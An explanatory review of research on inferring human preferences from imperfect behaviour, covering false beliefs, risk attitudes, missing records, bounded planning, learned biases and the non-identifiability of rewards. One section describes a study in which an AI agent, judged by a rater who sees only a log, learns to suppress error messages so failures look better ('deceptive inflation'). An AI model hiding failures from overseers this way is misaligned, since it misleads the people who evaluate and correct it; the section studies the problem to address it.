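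Once the machine has estimated the user's beliefs about the dynamics, it can use them in an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method to infer the reward in a new task. It can also help the user directly, without knowing their reward, by working out where they expect an input to lead and taking the action that actually comes closest to leading there.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated users, who moved around a seven-by-seven grid with their direction buttons scrambled. A method that assumed the users understood the buttons learned the wrong rewards. The same method recovered accurate rewards when the users' beliefs were estimated first. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect from the example of Anna and the café.

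They tested direct help on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order. The algorithm inferred from unassisted play that people acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. When the algorithm corrected for this, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

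The correction evidently helped, but the study cannot show that the players' errors came from a false belief. A player who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions would also act as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but lack the computing power to plan with them. The assisted spacecraft also flew 30 per cent more slowly on average, which might make the game easier for anyone. Whether the player holds a false belief hardly matters for landing the spacecraft, but it would matter if the machine tried to fix the problem by explaining the physics to the player.

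### Attitudes to risk

Economists have a standard model for people who face known risks and still do not choose the option with the best average result. It is called cumulative prospect theory, and Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, built it into robots. The model distorts both rewards and probabilities before it applies the softmax. A gain R counts as R^a and a loss of size L counts as −λL^b. With a and b below 1, each additional unit matters less than the one before, and with λ above 1, losses matter more than gains. For a gamble with a single prize, a probability p counts as

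w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

With c below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. At c = 0.6, a probability of 0.2 counts as 0.26 and 0.8 counts as 0.60.

In one experiment, a person and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed four times in five, so it was worth 21 on average. Noisy rationality predicts that at least half of people will build the unstable tower, whatever the value of β, but most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable one. Prospect theory can accommodate this result. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.6, it values the stable tower at 4.5 and the unstable one at 2.7.

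The driving survey gave a similar result. Thirty people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant a fine for lateness, and being caught by the red light meant a $500 ticket. When the light had a 5 per cent chance of turning red, driving on was better on average, but most people still stopped. The risk-aware model predicted this and the noise model did not. When the chance was 95 per cent, stopping was the better choice, and the two models did equally well. In other questions, where one option was far better than the other, people chose it 93 per cent of the time, so the risk-aware model seems to help mainly when the options are close in value.

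These comparisons favour the model with more parameters. In the cup survey, Kwon and colleagues judged both models by how well they matched the choices used to fit them, and prospect theory is flexible enough to match nearly anything. For example, changing a from 0.5 to 0.9 puts the unstable tower ahead, at 17.2 to 14.8. A laboratory test with ten people is more informative, because it measured whether the predictions were useful. People built the stable tower in three quarters of the trials. The robot that assumed noisy rationality kept reaching for the same cup as its partner, while the risk-aware robot stayed out of the way, so it and its partner finished sooner and its arm travelled a shorter distance.

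Both robots had been told the points and the odds. If a robot had to infer the rewards, it would be unclear what R^a means. It may describe a mistake, as Kwon and colleagues suppose when they call the stable tower suboptimal. Or the person may simply not want 105 points five times as much as 20, in which case R^a is their reward function and they have made no mistake. The robot can leave this question open if it only has to avoid a collision, but not if it chooses a tower on the person's behalf. It should then choose the unstable tower if R^a describes a mistake, and the stable one if R^a is the person's reward function.

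### Records that omit what the expert saw

A good decision can look bad when the observer has less information than the person who made it. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors choose correctly every time, but the hospital's data do not include blood pressure. An observer using the softmax sees B chosen three times as often as A, infers, at β = 1, that B's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, and concludes that the doctors err a quarter of the time. A machine acting on this reward function would give B to everyone.

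Economists derive the softmax from perfect choices made for reasons the observer cannot see, but the version that Rawat and Rust set out for repeated choices does not cover this case. It requires those reasons to be drawn afresh each time, given what the observer does see, and to have no influence on what happens next. A patient's blood pressure violates both conditions, because it usually lasts from one visit to the next and affects how the patient fares.

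Benac and colleagues assume that the experts chose nearly optimally and ask how much information must be missing from the records for that to be true. Their method first fits one reward function to the recorded data. It then keeps that function fixed and finds, for each patient or trip, the smallest change to the rewards that makes the recorded actions look nearly optimal. The average size of these changes measures how much the records may have left out.

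The measure gave the expected results on simulated data, where the researchers knew what they had hidden. In a navigation task, the average change was 1.2 when one hidden fact decided one turn, 1.1 when the same fact decided two turns, and 2.7 when each turn depended on a separate hidden fact. The researchers then applied the method to intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With every recorded variable included, an ordinary method matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' actions, and allowing for missing information raised this to 89 per cent. The average change was 5.6, compared with 13.7 when the method used only the time of each decision.

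The rise to 89 per cent is not evidence that the clinicians were right. The method looked for changes that would make their actions look optimal, and a large enough set of changes can do that for any sequence of actions, even a careless one. It also can't identify the missing information. The result is useful as a warning against treating the records as a list of good and bad decisions. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the method involves a choice between trusting the data and trusting the doctors.

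### Judges who see only part of the work

In the opposite case, the person supplying the evidence lacks information. A rater whose comparisons help to train a language model may see only a short report of a task, not the work behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if the training method assumes that the rater saw everything. The rater in its model uses what is visible to form a belief about what happened, works out how good each attempt would be on average, and chooses between the attempts with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Given that belief, the rater makes only random mistakes. But the choices show only how good the attempts looked, and the training method treats them as evidence of how good the attempts were.

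In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while the rater reads the log, and the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose that a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with the error suppressed is worth −10 because nobody will fix it, and leaving the system alone is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a suppressed failure and a 90 per cent chance that the agent never tried, and so scores the log at −1. Suppressing the error therefore raises the agent's score from −5 to −1, while the real outcome worsens from −5 to −10. A rater who put the chance of suppression at 80 per cent would score the same log at −8, which is worse than the −5 for a visible error, so training would no longer favour suppression.

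A suspicious rater can also mislead the agent. In a second example, a successful installation prints no message by default, and a rater who doubts that silence means success will teach the agent to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the fault in the first example deceptive inflation: a policy looks better than a reference policy while making the rater overestimate it more. They call the fault in the second overjustification: a policy reduces the rater's underestimation but achieves a worse real result. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that does not also look best.

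Lang and colleagues model the rater's beliefs and use that model to infer the reward from the rater's feedback, as Evans and colleagues would recommend. In four tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs were known exactly, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected training found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck because, under their theory, the feedback in that case did not determine the answer.

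Even a correct model of the rater's beliefs can leave the reward uncertain, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. When the software installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's feedback therefore depends only on the average reward of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function that gives an enormous value to success with suppression, and a correspondingly low one to success without it, fits every comparison the rater could make. An agent trained on it would suppress errors. More comparisons cannot solve this, though letting the rater see everything in some cases might. Developers would also have to find out what raters believe. Those beliefs may differ from one rater to the next and, as Lang and colleagues point out, will not cover every detail of a complex task.

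### A list without an end

Temptation, false beliefs, attitudes to risk and partial views are only some of the things that affect people's choices. People also respond to how a question is framed, underestimate how long their work will take and stick to habits. A critic can reasonably object that nobody will ever list all such errors, and that a machine with an incomplete list will misread anyone whose errors are missing from it.

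Evans and colleagues wrote their model of Alice as a short computer program in a language that performs Bayesian inference automatically. To add a bias, a researcher changes a few lines that describe how the person plans, and the software works out what the observed choices imply under the new model. The researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which bias a given person has, because the machine can assign probabilities to many models at once.

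This makes each bias easy to write, but using it can still take a lot of computation. With ten possible values for each of five unknowns, the computer has 100,000 combinations to examine, and with ten unknowns it has ten billion. Methods that avoid checking every combination would reduce the computation but not the ambiguity, because every bias on the list is another possible explanation of the same walk, as the closed noodle shop was for Beth. The computer will still treat a bias left off the list as noise or, if it repeats, as a preference.

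The experiments suggest that a machine built for one purpose may need only a short list of human errors. Reddy and colleagues described Lunar Lander with seven adjustable parameters, and the speed of the game mattered far more than the other six. Kwon and colleagues found that risk distorted choices mainly when the options were nearly equal. In both cases, though, the researchers found the error that mattered by giving people tasks whose rewards were already known.

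## The case for modelling limited planning and learning

People cannot think everything through before they act, and this may cause many of the errors on such a list. For example, a cook might find out halfway through a recipe that there is no flour because they started without checking every step, rather than because of a specific bias. A machine that models people's limited planning can predict many such mistakes without anyone naming them in advance.

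The softmax has no such limit. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that a person could follow it exactly only by estimating the value of every option perfectly. Anna would have to calculate the Q-value of each move without error and then choose among the moves carelessly. The machine has to do the same calculation for every goal she might have before it can interpret her first step. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, argue that this calculation is infeasible for all but the simplest problems, and instead model someone who plans badly but carries out the plan faithfully.

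### Planning a little at a time

The person in their model has a goal, such as fetching a particular gem from a maze, and searches for a way to reach it. The search spreads outwards from where the person stands, one state at a time. For each state s that the person might consider next, the model adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough guess h(s) of the distance still to go. The person is most likely to consider the states with the lowest totals:

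P(s) ∝ exp(−β(c(s) + h(s)))

This is the same softmax as before, but β now measures how carefully the person searches instead of how carefully they act. The guess h(s) can be crude. In the maze, it may be the number of squares to the gem, ignoring walls and doors.

The person stops searching after a random number of states, called the budget. In the main experiments the budget averages 38 states, and very short and very long searches are rare. When the budget runs out, the person heads for the last state the search selected, usually a promising one, and starts a new search from there with a new budget. They also search again if something unexpected happens. Otherwise they follow their current plan.

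Earlier models of short-sighted people gave no value to anything beyond a fixed number of steps. In a maze where only the gem is worth anything, a person modelled this way has no reason to prefer any direction until the gem is within that many steps. The person in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model uses the guess h(s), so they head for the gem from the start, which sometimes gets them into trouble.

### Keeping track of the plans

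An observer who wanted exact probabilities would have to consider every plan the person might have made at every moment, and there are far too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, that uses a sample of these plans.

It begins by drawing a set of hypotheses, ten for each possible goal in the main experiments. Each hypothesis is a simulated person with one goal, no plan yet and a weight of 1. When the real person moves, every simulated person moves too. Those who already have a plan for that step follow it, which takes almost no computation. Those whose plans have run out each draw a new search budget and plan the next stretch.

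The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the latest observation if that hypothesis were true. It allows for small discrepancies, but with the settings used in the experiments, this probability is about 3,000 times smaller when the simulated person is one square away from the real one than when they are in the same place. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by hypotheses with that goal.

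After a while, a few hypotheses hold most of the weight. When the weight becomes too concentrated, the algorithm resamples by drawing a new set of hypotheses from the old one in proportion to their weights. This duplicates hypotheses with high weights and drops those with low weights, which can remove a goal that later turns out to be the right one. To address this, an optional step called rejuvenation proposes changes to the surviving hypotheses. One kind of change replaces the goal, preferably with one close to where the person now is. The other goes back to the point where the simulated path left the real one and plans again from there. The algorithm uses a standard acceptance rule to decide which changes to keep.

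### A dead end

In one example, a maze contains a red, a yellow and a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The way to the blue gem has more than one door, so anyone who wants it should first collect two keys at the bottom of the maze. The player picks up a different key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores the two keys at the bottom and uses their only key to open the first door on the way to the blue gem. The player can now never reach the blue gem.

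An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the player did not want the blue gem, because nobody who wanted it and thought ahead would have opened that door. The sampled planners lead to a different conclusion. Suppose that every simulated player picks up the first key, so the three goals are still equally probable. Eight in ten of those who want the yellow or the blue gem walk past the red door, but only one in ten of those who want the red gem do. The probability of red falls to 0.06 and the other two rise to 0.47 each. Next, suppose that three in ten of the remaining blue-gem players have planning budgets too small to reveal the second door, and so open the first one. Only one in fifty of the others open it, by some odd route. The probability of blue rises to 0.93 because the mistake, though uncommon even among players who want the blue gem, is much rarer among the others.

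These numbers are invented, but the algorithm's actual output followed the same pattern. No gem had a clear lead at the first key, the probability of red fell when the player passed the door, and blue became the clear favourite at about the time of the fatal mistake. With a softmax method, red became the favourite and remained so. One reason is that discounting shrinks the differences between Q-values when a goal is far away. With γ = 0.9 and β = 5, someone choosing whether to step towards or away from a gem worth 1 steps towards it with probability 0.67 if it is three steps away, but 0.53 if it is twenty steps away. Purposeful walking therefore counts as evidence for whichever goal is near. Once the player was stuck and could reach no goal, every action was equally good under every hypothesis, so the softmax method's probabilities stopped changing.

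The two models also lead to different inferences about people who turn back. In another maze, the player sets off with one key, then returns for a second. Under the softmax, undoing a step is a fairly likely accident, so the method continued to favour the gem the player had first seemed to want. In the other model, people carry out their plans faithfully, so turning back means that the player has made a new plan, and the algorithm switched to the right gem.

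### Accuracy, speed and human judgement

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in four domains. One was the maze. In the others, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and an attacker breaks into computer servers with one of 20 aims. The server domain has about 10³⁰ states, too many to visit, so the softmax methods computed Q-values from a sample. One version sampled states at random. The other, the "oracle", was given in advance the states the observed people would pass through, which no real observer would have. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and the average computing time per action.

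| Domain (number of goals) | Inverse plan search | Softmax, random states | Softmax, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Maze (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block words (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attacks (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

In the taxi domain, which has only 125 states, the ordinary softmax method was better and faster than plan search. In the maze and the server attacks, it did no better than guessing, despite using far more computation. The running times come from different programming languages and processors, but the number of states examined shows a similar gap. In the maze, plan search examined about 2,100 states, compared with 250,000 for the softmax method.

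The comparison favours plan search more than it appears to, because the simulated people who made mistakes planned exactly as the algorithm assumes, with the same settings. An older method, which penalises a path for each step it takes beyond the length of the shortest one, ranked the true goal first more often in all four domains. However, it needed up to 30 times as much computation per action and cannot represent a plan that fails permanently. The timed tests also left out rejuvenation, which is slow and hard to tune, but the dead-end example depended on it. The evidence that the algorithm is fast therefore comes from a different version than the evidence that it copes with failure.

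Five people also provided moves for the maze and block-stacking tasks. The algorithm ranked their goals first in 79 per cent of cases in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks. This was about as often as for simulated planners in the maze, but less often for the blocks. However, the experimenters recorded the moves once a player reached the goal, so the human data appear to contain no dead ends. The dead ends in the study came from paths that the researchers had designed.

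They showed ten such paths, six of them with serious mistakes, to a small group of people (eight according to the paper, five according to its supplement), who judged every few steps which gem the player wanted. These judgements correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's probabilities and at 0.51 with those of the softmax oracle. In the example where the player turns back, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. People evidently expect others to plan in short stretches, although a group this small provides little evidence of how generally they do so.

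### How far ahead a person looks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the typical budget in advance, whereas Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer each person's budget together with their goal in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. The budget is an unobserved number that sets how long a step-by-step reasoning procedure runs before the person acts, and the data determine which values are plausible.

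A budget and a rationality coefficient predict different patterns of mistakes. A chess player who looks three moves ahead will always find a win that takes two moves and always miss a win that takes six, whereas a noisy player will miss some of each. Jacob and colleagues tested their model on inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or outperformed softmax models. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill and the difficulty of the task, which suggests that they measure something real.

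Suppose Anna prefers café A but looks only two steps ahead. From her office, B is two steps away and A is four, so she goes to B. From the station both are two steps away, and she goes to A. An observer who assumes her only errors are random sees one visit to each café and learns nothing about which she prefers. An observer who also considers limits on how far ahead she plans can explain both trips by a preference for A and short foresight, while a preference for B does not explain the trip from the station.

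Impatience would explain them too. With γ = 0.7 and values of 10 and 8, A is worth 2.4 from the office and B 3.9. Making A much more attractive would separate the two explanations. If A's value rises to 20, it is worth 4.8 from the office, so an impatient Anna walks there, but a short-sighted Anna still goes to B because she never considers A. An app designed to help Anna must distinguish the two cases, since a short-sighted Anna would be glad to hear about A and an impatient one already knows about it.

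Foresight may also vary from moment to moment in the same person. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built on a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a reward function to score people's moves above those of an artificial player, while the artificial player learns to earn that reward. Kim and colleagues use four artificial players in place of one. All share a single reward function, but each adds it up over a different number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. When training is over, a separate network learns how much weight to give each player in each state:

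P(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) πₕ(a|s)

Here πₕ is the policy of the player who looks h steps ahead and p(h|s) is its weight in state s.

They fitted this to 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, then tested it on maps and traffic they had kept out of training. The model's most probable action matched the person's 64.7 per cent of the time for pedestrians and 71.8 per cent for drivers. The figures for the standard adversarial method were 54.9 and 62.9 per cent. Holding the weights fixed within each episode gave 61.7 and 67.5 per cent, so about a third of the gain for pedestrians and half of it for drivers came from letting foresight vary with the situation. Near a vehicle, the model gave more weight to the shallower players on the crossing and to the deeper ones on the highway. Training took about four times as much computing time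 as the standard method.

Plain imitation predicted actions better still, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent, which is no surprise because it is trained only to predict. The case for modelling foresight therefore depends on what it reveals about preferences, and there the results are less encouraging. The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from the standard method, nearly as closely as the rewards from two training runs of their own method correlated with each other. Allowing for limited foresight greatly improved predictions of people's actions but changed the inferred preferences only a little. Nobody knows the participants' true preferences, so the study can't show whether the change was an improvement.

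Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire scores. More anxious people had less variable foresight (a correlation of −0.30), but controlling for task score weakened the correlation to −0.23, which was not significant. More impulsive drivers changed their foresight more near a vehicle, though repeated training runs on the highway data gave inconsistent results for who changed most.

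### A price for departing from a default

A budget counts the steps of a search. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, use a more abstract measure of effort, the distance between what a person does and what they would do by default. In their inverse bounded rational control, the person maximises

expected total reward − λ₁I₁ − λ₂I₂ − λ₃I₃

I₁ measures how far the person's way of choosing departs from a default. I₂ does the same for their picture of how the world works, and I₃ for the way they update their beliefs when they see something new. Each λ is the penalty per unit of the corresponding departure. Someone with a high λ₁ acts mostly from habit, and someone with a high λ₃ changes their beliefs little in response to new evidence.

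For a single choice with only the first price, and with the usual measure of divergence between two distributions, the best policy is

P(a) ∝ P₀(a) exp(R(a)/λ₁)

where P₀ is the default. If the default treats all options alike, this is the ordinary softmax with β = 1/λ₁. With an uneven default it gives a better account of the smoker who wants to quit. Suppose the default is to smoke on 95 per cent of days and λ₁ is 1. A person for whom not smoking is better by 1 then smokes on 87 per cent of days, and a person for whom smoking is better by 1 smokes on 98 per cent. Five days of smoking give odds of only 1.8 to 1 that the person prefers to smoke, where the ordinary softmax gave 148 to 1. One day without a cigarette multiplies the odds of wanting to quit by 6.6.

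However, the observer has to know the default. Smoking on 87 per cent of days fits an even default combined with a real preference for smoking just as well. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence. In their framework, the researcher imposes some parts of the model as a standard and learns the others from behaviour. They want to describe how people's decisions differ from an ideal, and they complain that most inverse reinforcement learning uses the reward only as a step towards copying what people do. A hospital that already knows what it wants from its doctors may find it useful to learn how habitual their decisions are or how slowly they respond to new evidence, but in the smoker's case the standard itself is in dispute.

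### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Sequential inverse plan search needs a list of possible goals, which had at most 20 entries in its tests. The method simulates a separate set of planners for each goal, so the computation grows with the list, and it can never infer a goal that isn't listed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a major limitation, since people can want indefinitely many things.

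*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) replaces the list with short computer programs. Each program takes a description of a scene and returns instructions for a robot's planner, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, starting with the largest". A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes several candidate programs based on one to three demonstrations. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if that program described the person's intention. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise the programs, and the process repeats.

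The score assumes softmax choice twice, once for the overall strategy and once for the movements that carry it out. It therefore depends on how easily a person could execute a strategy, not on the strategy's best execution. Suppose one strategy costs 1 when it works but works in only one attempt in ten, and another always works at a cost of 2. At β = 1, the first has an effective cost of 3.3 and the second of 2, so the model predicts that people will prefer the second. The planner also generates strategies the person could have used but did not. Unless a shorter route was available, going past the sink is not evidence that the person wanted to go there.

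A few demonstrations can be enough to infer a preference because much of the evidence comes from unlikely details. If only one in fifty efficient ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps it upright throughout, then a single demonstration that does so favours "keep it upright" over "anything goes" by 50 to 1.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 sorting tasks in a flat simulated world. On the 25 mainly spatial tasks, the inferred program produced the right behaviour in new scenes 30 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 59 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the figures were 19 and 22 per cent. On tasks that also involved counting or conditions ("if there is a triangle, move the circles"), the success rate after three demonstrations was 24 per cent with the scores and 14 per cent without them. The method was also tested with a real robot arm on four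 long tidying tasks, and it found the right program for three. When its plans were checked in reconstructions of new scenes, 42 per cent succeeded after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three, compared with 10 per cent after three without the scores. On the physical robot, some plans also failed because the gripper missed or dropped an object.

The open-ended set of goals requires a lot of computation, because the planner has to work out many complete movements for each strategy of each program. The method depends on graphics processors to do this in parallel. It can infer goals from inefficient demonstrations but, unlike sequential inverse plan search, not from failed ones, because a program scores zero if the demonstration does not achieve what the program specifies. If a person tries to put the mug on the coaster and knocks it off the table, the method therefore rules out the true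 explanation.

### People who are still learning

All of these planners know how much they value their goal, but somebody new to the neighbourhood does not. Suppose a newcomer goes to café B three times, tries café A, and then goes to A twice more. An observer who assumes a fixed policy counts three visits to each and cannot tell which the newcomer prefers. Another observer assumes that the newcomer started with B because they found it first, and only compared the two after trying A. This observer ignores the first four visits and counts the last two. At β = 1 and a difference of 1, the probability that the newcomer prefers A is then 0.88.

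A learner can even reveal more than an expert. Suppose an experienced customer with β = 5 likes A better than B by 2 and better than C by 4. This customer will visit B about once in 22,000 trips and C almost never, so an observer will not learn in a lifetime whether the customer prefers B or C. A newcomer who tries C once, returns to B several times and then settles on A gives some evidence about all three. This advantage depends on knowing how the newcomer learns. An observer who mistook the early visits for settled taste would learn less from the newcomer than from the expert, or would draw a false conclusion.

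Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can be sure of when it knows only a little about how a person learns. In their example, the observer is a film service whose customer is still discovering which genres they enjoy. The service sees what the customer chooses but not how much they enjoy it. In one version of the problem, the learner has "no regret", meaning that their average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then identify good choices by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total loss is at most f(T) after T choices, the observer's total loss is at most f(T) + 1.

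But it can't recover the rest of the reward function. A customer who watches thrillers from the first day onwards has no regret whether they like only thrillers or like all films equally. Observing the customer for longer can't distinguish these two cases, so any method must be badly wrong about at least one of them. If a service can infer only the best option, it has no basis for choosing what to recommend once the thrillers run out, which is when reward inference was supposed to beat imitation.

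The other version assumes a softmax learner with a known β whose estimates of the rewards gradually approach the true ones. The observer can recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, by counting how often the person has chosen each option and inverting the softmax formula. Early mistakes distort the counts, but their influence fades. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and a newcomer with β = 1 chooses at random for 20 visits before learning the difference. From the average counts, the observer would estimate a difference of 0.78 after 100 visits and 0.98 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error does not grow much faster than that, so the observer's average error goes to zero.

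The proof requires that the person has tried every option at least once, and the guarantee becomes weak when some options are rare. Simple counting also ignores the order of the choices, which is the most informative part of a learner's behaviour. For the softmax learner, there is only a conjecture about whether a more sophisticated method would do better on other measures of error. The theory is presented without experiments. It also brings back the assumption that models of limited planning were meant to replace, because its learner eventually estimates the value of each option perfectly but still chooses among them at random.

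## The case for learning a person's biases from data, and what behaviour alone cannot show

Researchers wrote all of these planners by hand and used data only to adjust their settings. The machine could instead start with a very flexible model of planning and learn from examples how people choose actions based on what they want.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes too late. The student probably underestimated the work. A machine whose only model of error is hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

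### A planner that learns to make the same mistakes

Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for every action in every place on the map. Its structure imitates the repeated calculation of Q-values, but training sets its weights, so it can learn to miscalculate the values in the same way as the person. The network is differentiable, so a computer can work out how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted actions.

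The machine can therefore infer rewards in two stages. It is first trained on maps where both the rewards and the person's actions are known, adjusting the weights until the network predicts those actions. It then keeps the weights fixed and turns to maps with unknown rewards, where it adjusts a guess at the rewards until the network again predicts what the person did. If the network has learned that this person tends to stop at a small prize on the way to a large one, then stopping at a small prize is only weak evidence that the person wanted it most.

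The method assumes that the person plans in the same way on all similar maps and that the rewards on some of them are known. A second version replaces the known rewards with the assumption that the person is close to optimal. The machine generates maps and rewards, computes optimal behaviour for them and trains the network to imitate it. It then adjusts the network's weights and its estimates of the person's rewards together to fit the person's actual behaviour. Shah and colleagues hoped that starting this way would lead the network to model the person as a slightly flawed maximiser rather than as something stranger.

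### How the learned planners scored

They tested both versions on twelve simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One person planned perfectly. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight of the temptation. One looked only a short way ahead, one was overconfident that moves would turn out as expected, and one was underconfident. The other six had the same planners with softmax noise added. The machine saw 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first version it knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much reward the machine would earn, as a percentage of the maximum, if it planned perfectly for the reward function it had inferred.

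| What the machine used | All twelve | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with noise | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Network trained on noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Network trained on the person, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Network trained on the person, assumed near-optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
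| Exact planner, perfect choice assumed | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

On average, learning the planner beat assuming noisy rationality by ten points when some rewards were known and by seven when none were. The first four rows all use the same kind of network, so these differences come from what it learned. The largest gains were for the two noisy discounters, where knowing some rewards raised the score from about 76 to nearly 99. For the noisy overconfident person, learning the planner with some rewards known scored 79, below the 84 for noisy rationality.

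Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because the network only approximates planning. The exact planner scored 98 per cent with the perfect demonstrator, about ten points more than either learned planner. It also outscored both with all five noise-free biased demonstrators, even though it wrongly assumed those demonstrators were perfect. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and that machines will for now need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

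That conclusion seems too strong for people who are noisy as well as biased. The exact planner failed badly with most of the noisy demonstrators, and its average over all twelve was lower than that of either learned planner. The comparison does not include an exact planner that allows for noise, which would be the fairest rival. The scoring was also lenient, because a machine could do well by finding the single best square and staying there. Shah and colleagues suggest this is why assuming perfect choice worked so well for people who reliably reached that square.

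Shah and colleagues also ran the second version without first training the network to plan perfectly, so it had to learn the planner and the rewards together from scratch. The rewards it inferred were almost worthless, earning 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Although this version had learned almost nothing about what people want, it was the best at predicting what they would do. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed in place, it predicted the perfect planner's actions 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version that had started from perfect planning.

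### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain how this can happen. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). If π is the policy a person follows, any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is a decomposition of π. The machine observes π and has to find the right pair.

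They prove that every reward function can be paired with a planner so that the two together fit the person's behaviour, π. For example, a reward function might give the person a point for each broken bone. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π would still fit the behaviour perfectly when paired with it. The same planner works for any other reward function, so behaviour alone rules out none of them.

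A planner that ignores its input looks like a trick, but it is not the only way to get a perfect fit. Take a person who can either smoke or not smoke, and who smokes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that can be built from any policy, and for the smoker they are these:

| Pair | How the planner chooses | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Smokes, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
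| Greedy | Takes the action with the higher immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lower immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

The indifferent pair describes someone who wants nothing. The greedy pair describes someone who wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake, while the anti-greedy pair describes someone who gets everything wrong. A more familiar explanation is that the person wants to quit smoking but gives in when a cigarette is within reach, but it fits the behaviour no better than these three. The anti-greedy pair also implies that the person would rather not smoke. However, it would imply that someone who waits for a gap in the traffic would rather be run over, because it treats everything a person does as a mistake.

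### Why more observation does not help

Observing a person in more varied surroundings reduces ordinary reward ambiguity, which exists even when people choose perfectly, but it does not reduce the ambiguity between planners and rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Every planner-reward pair that fits this policy implies the same behaviour in all of those situations, so no further observation could distinguish the pairs.

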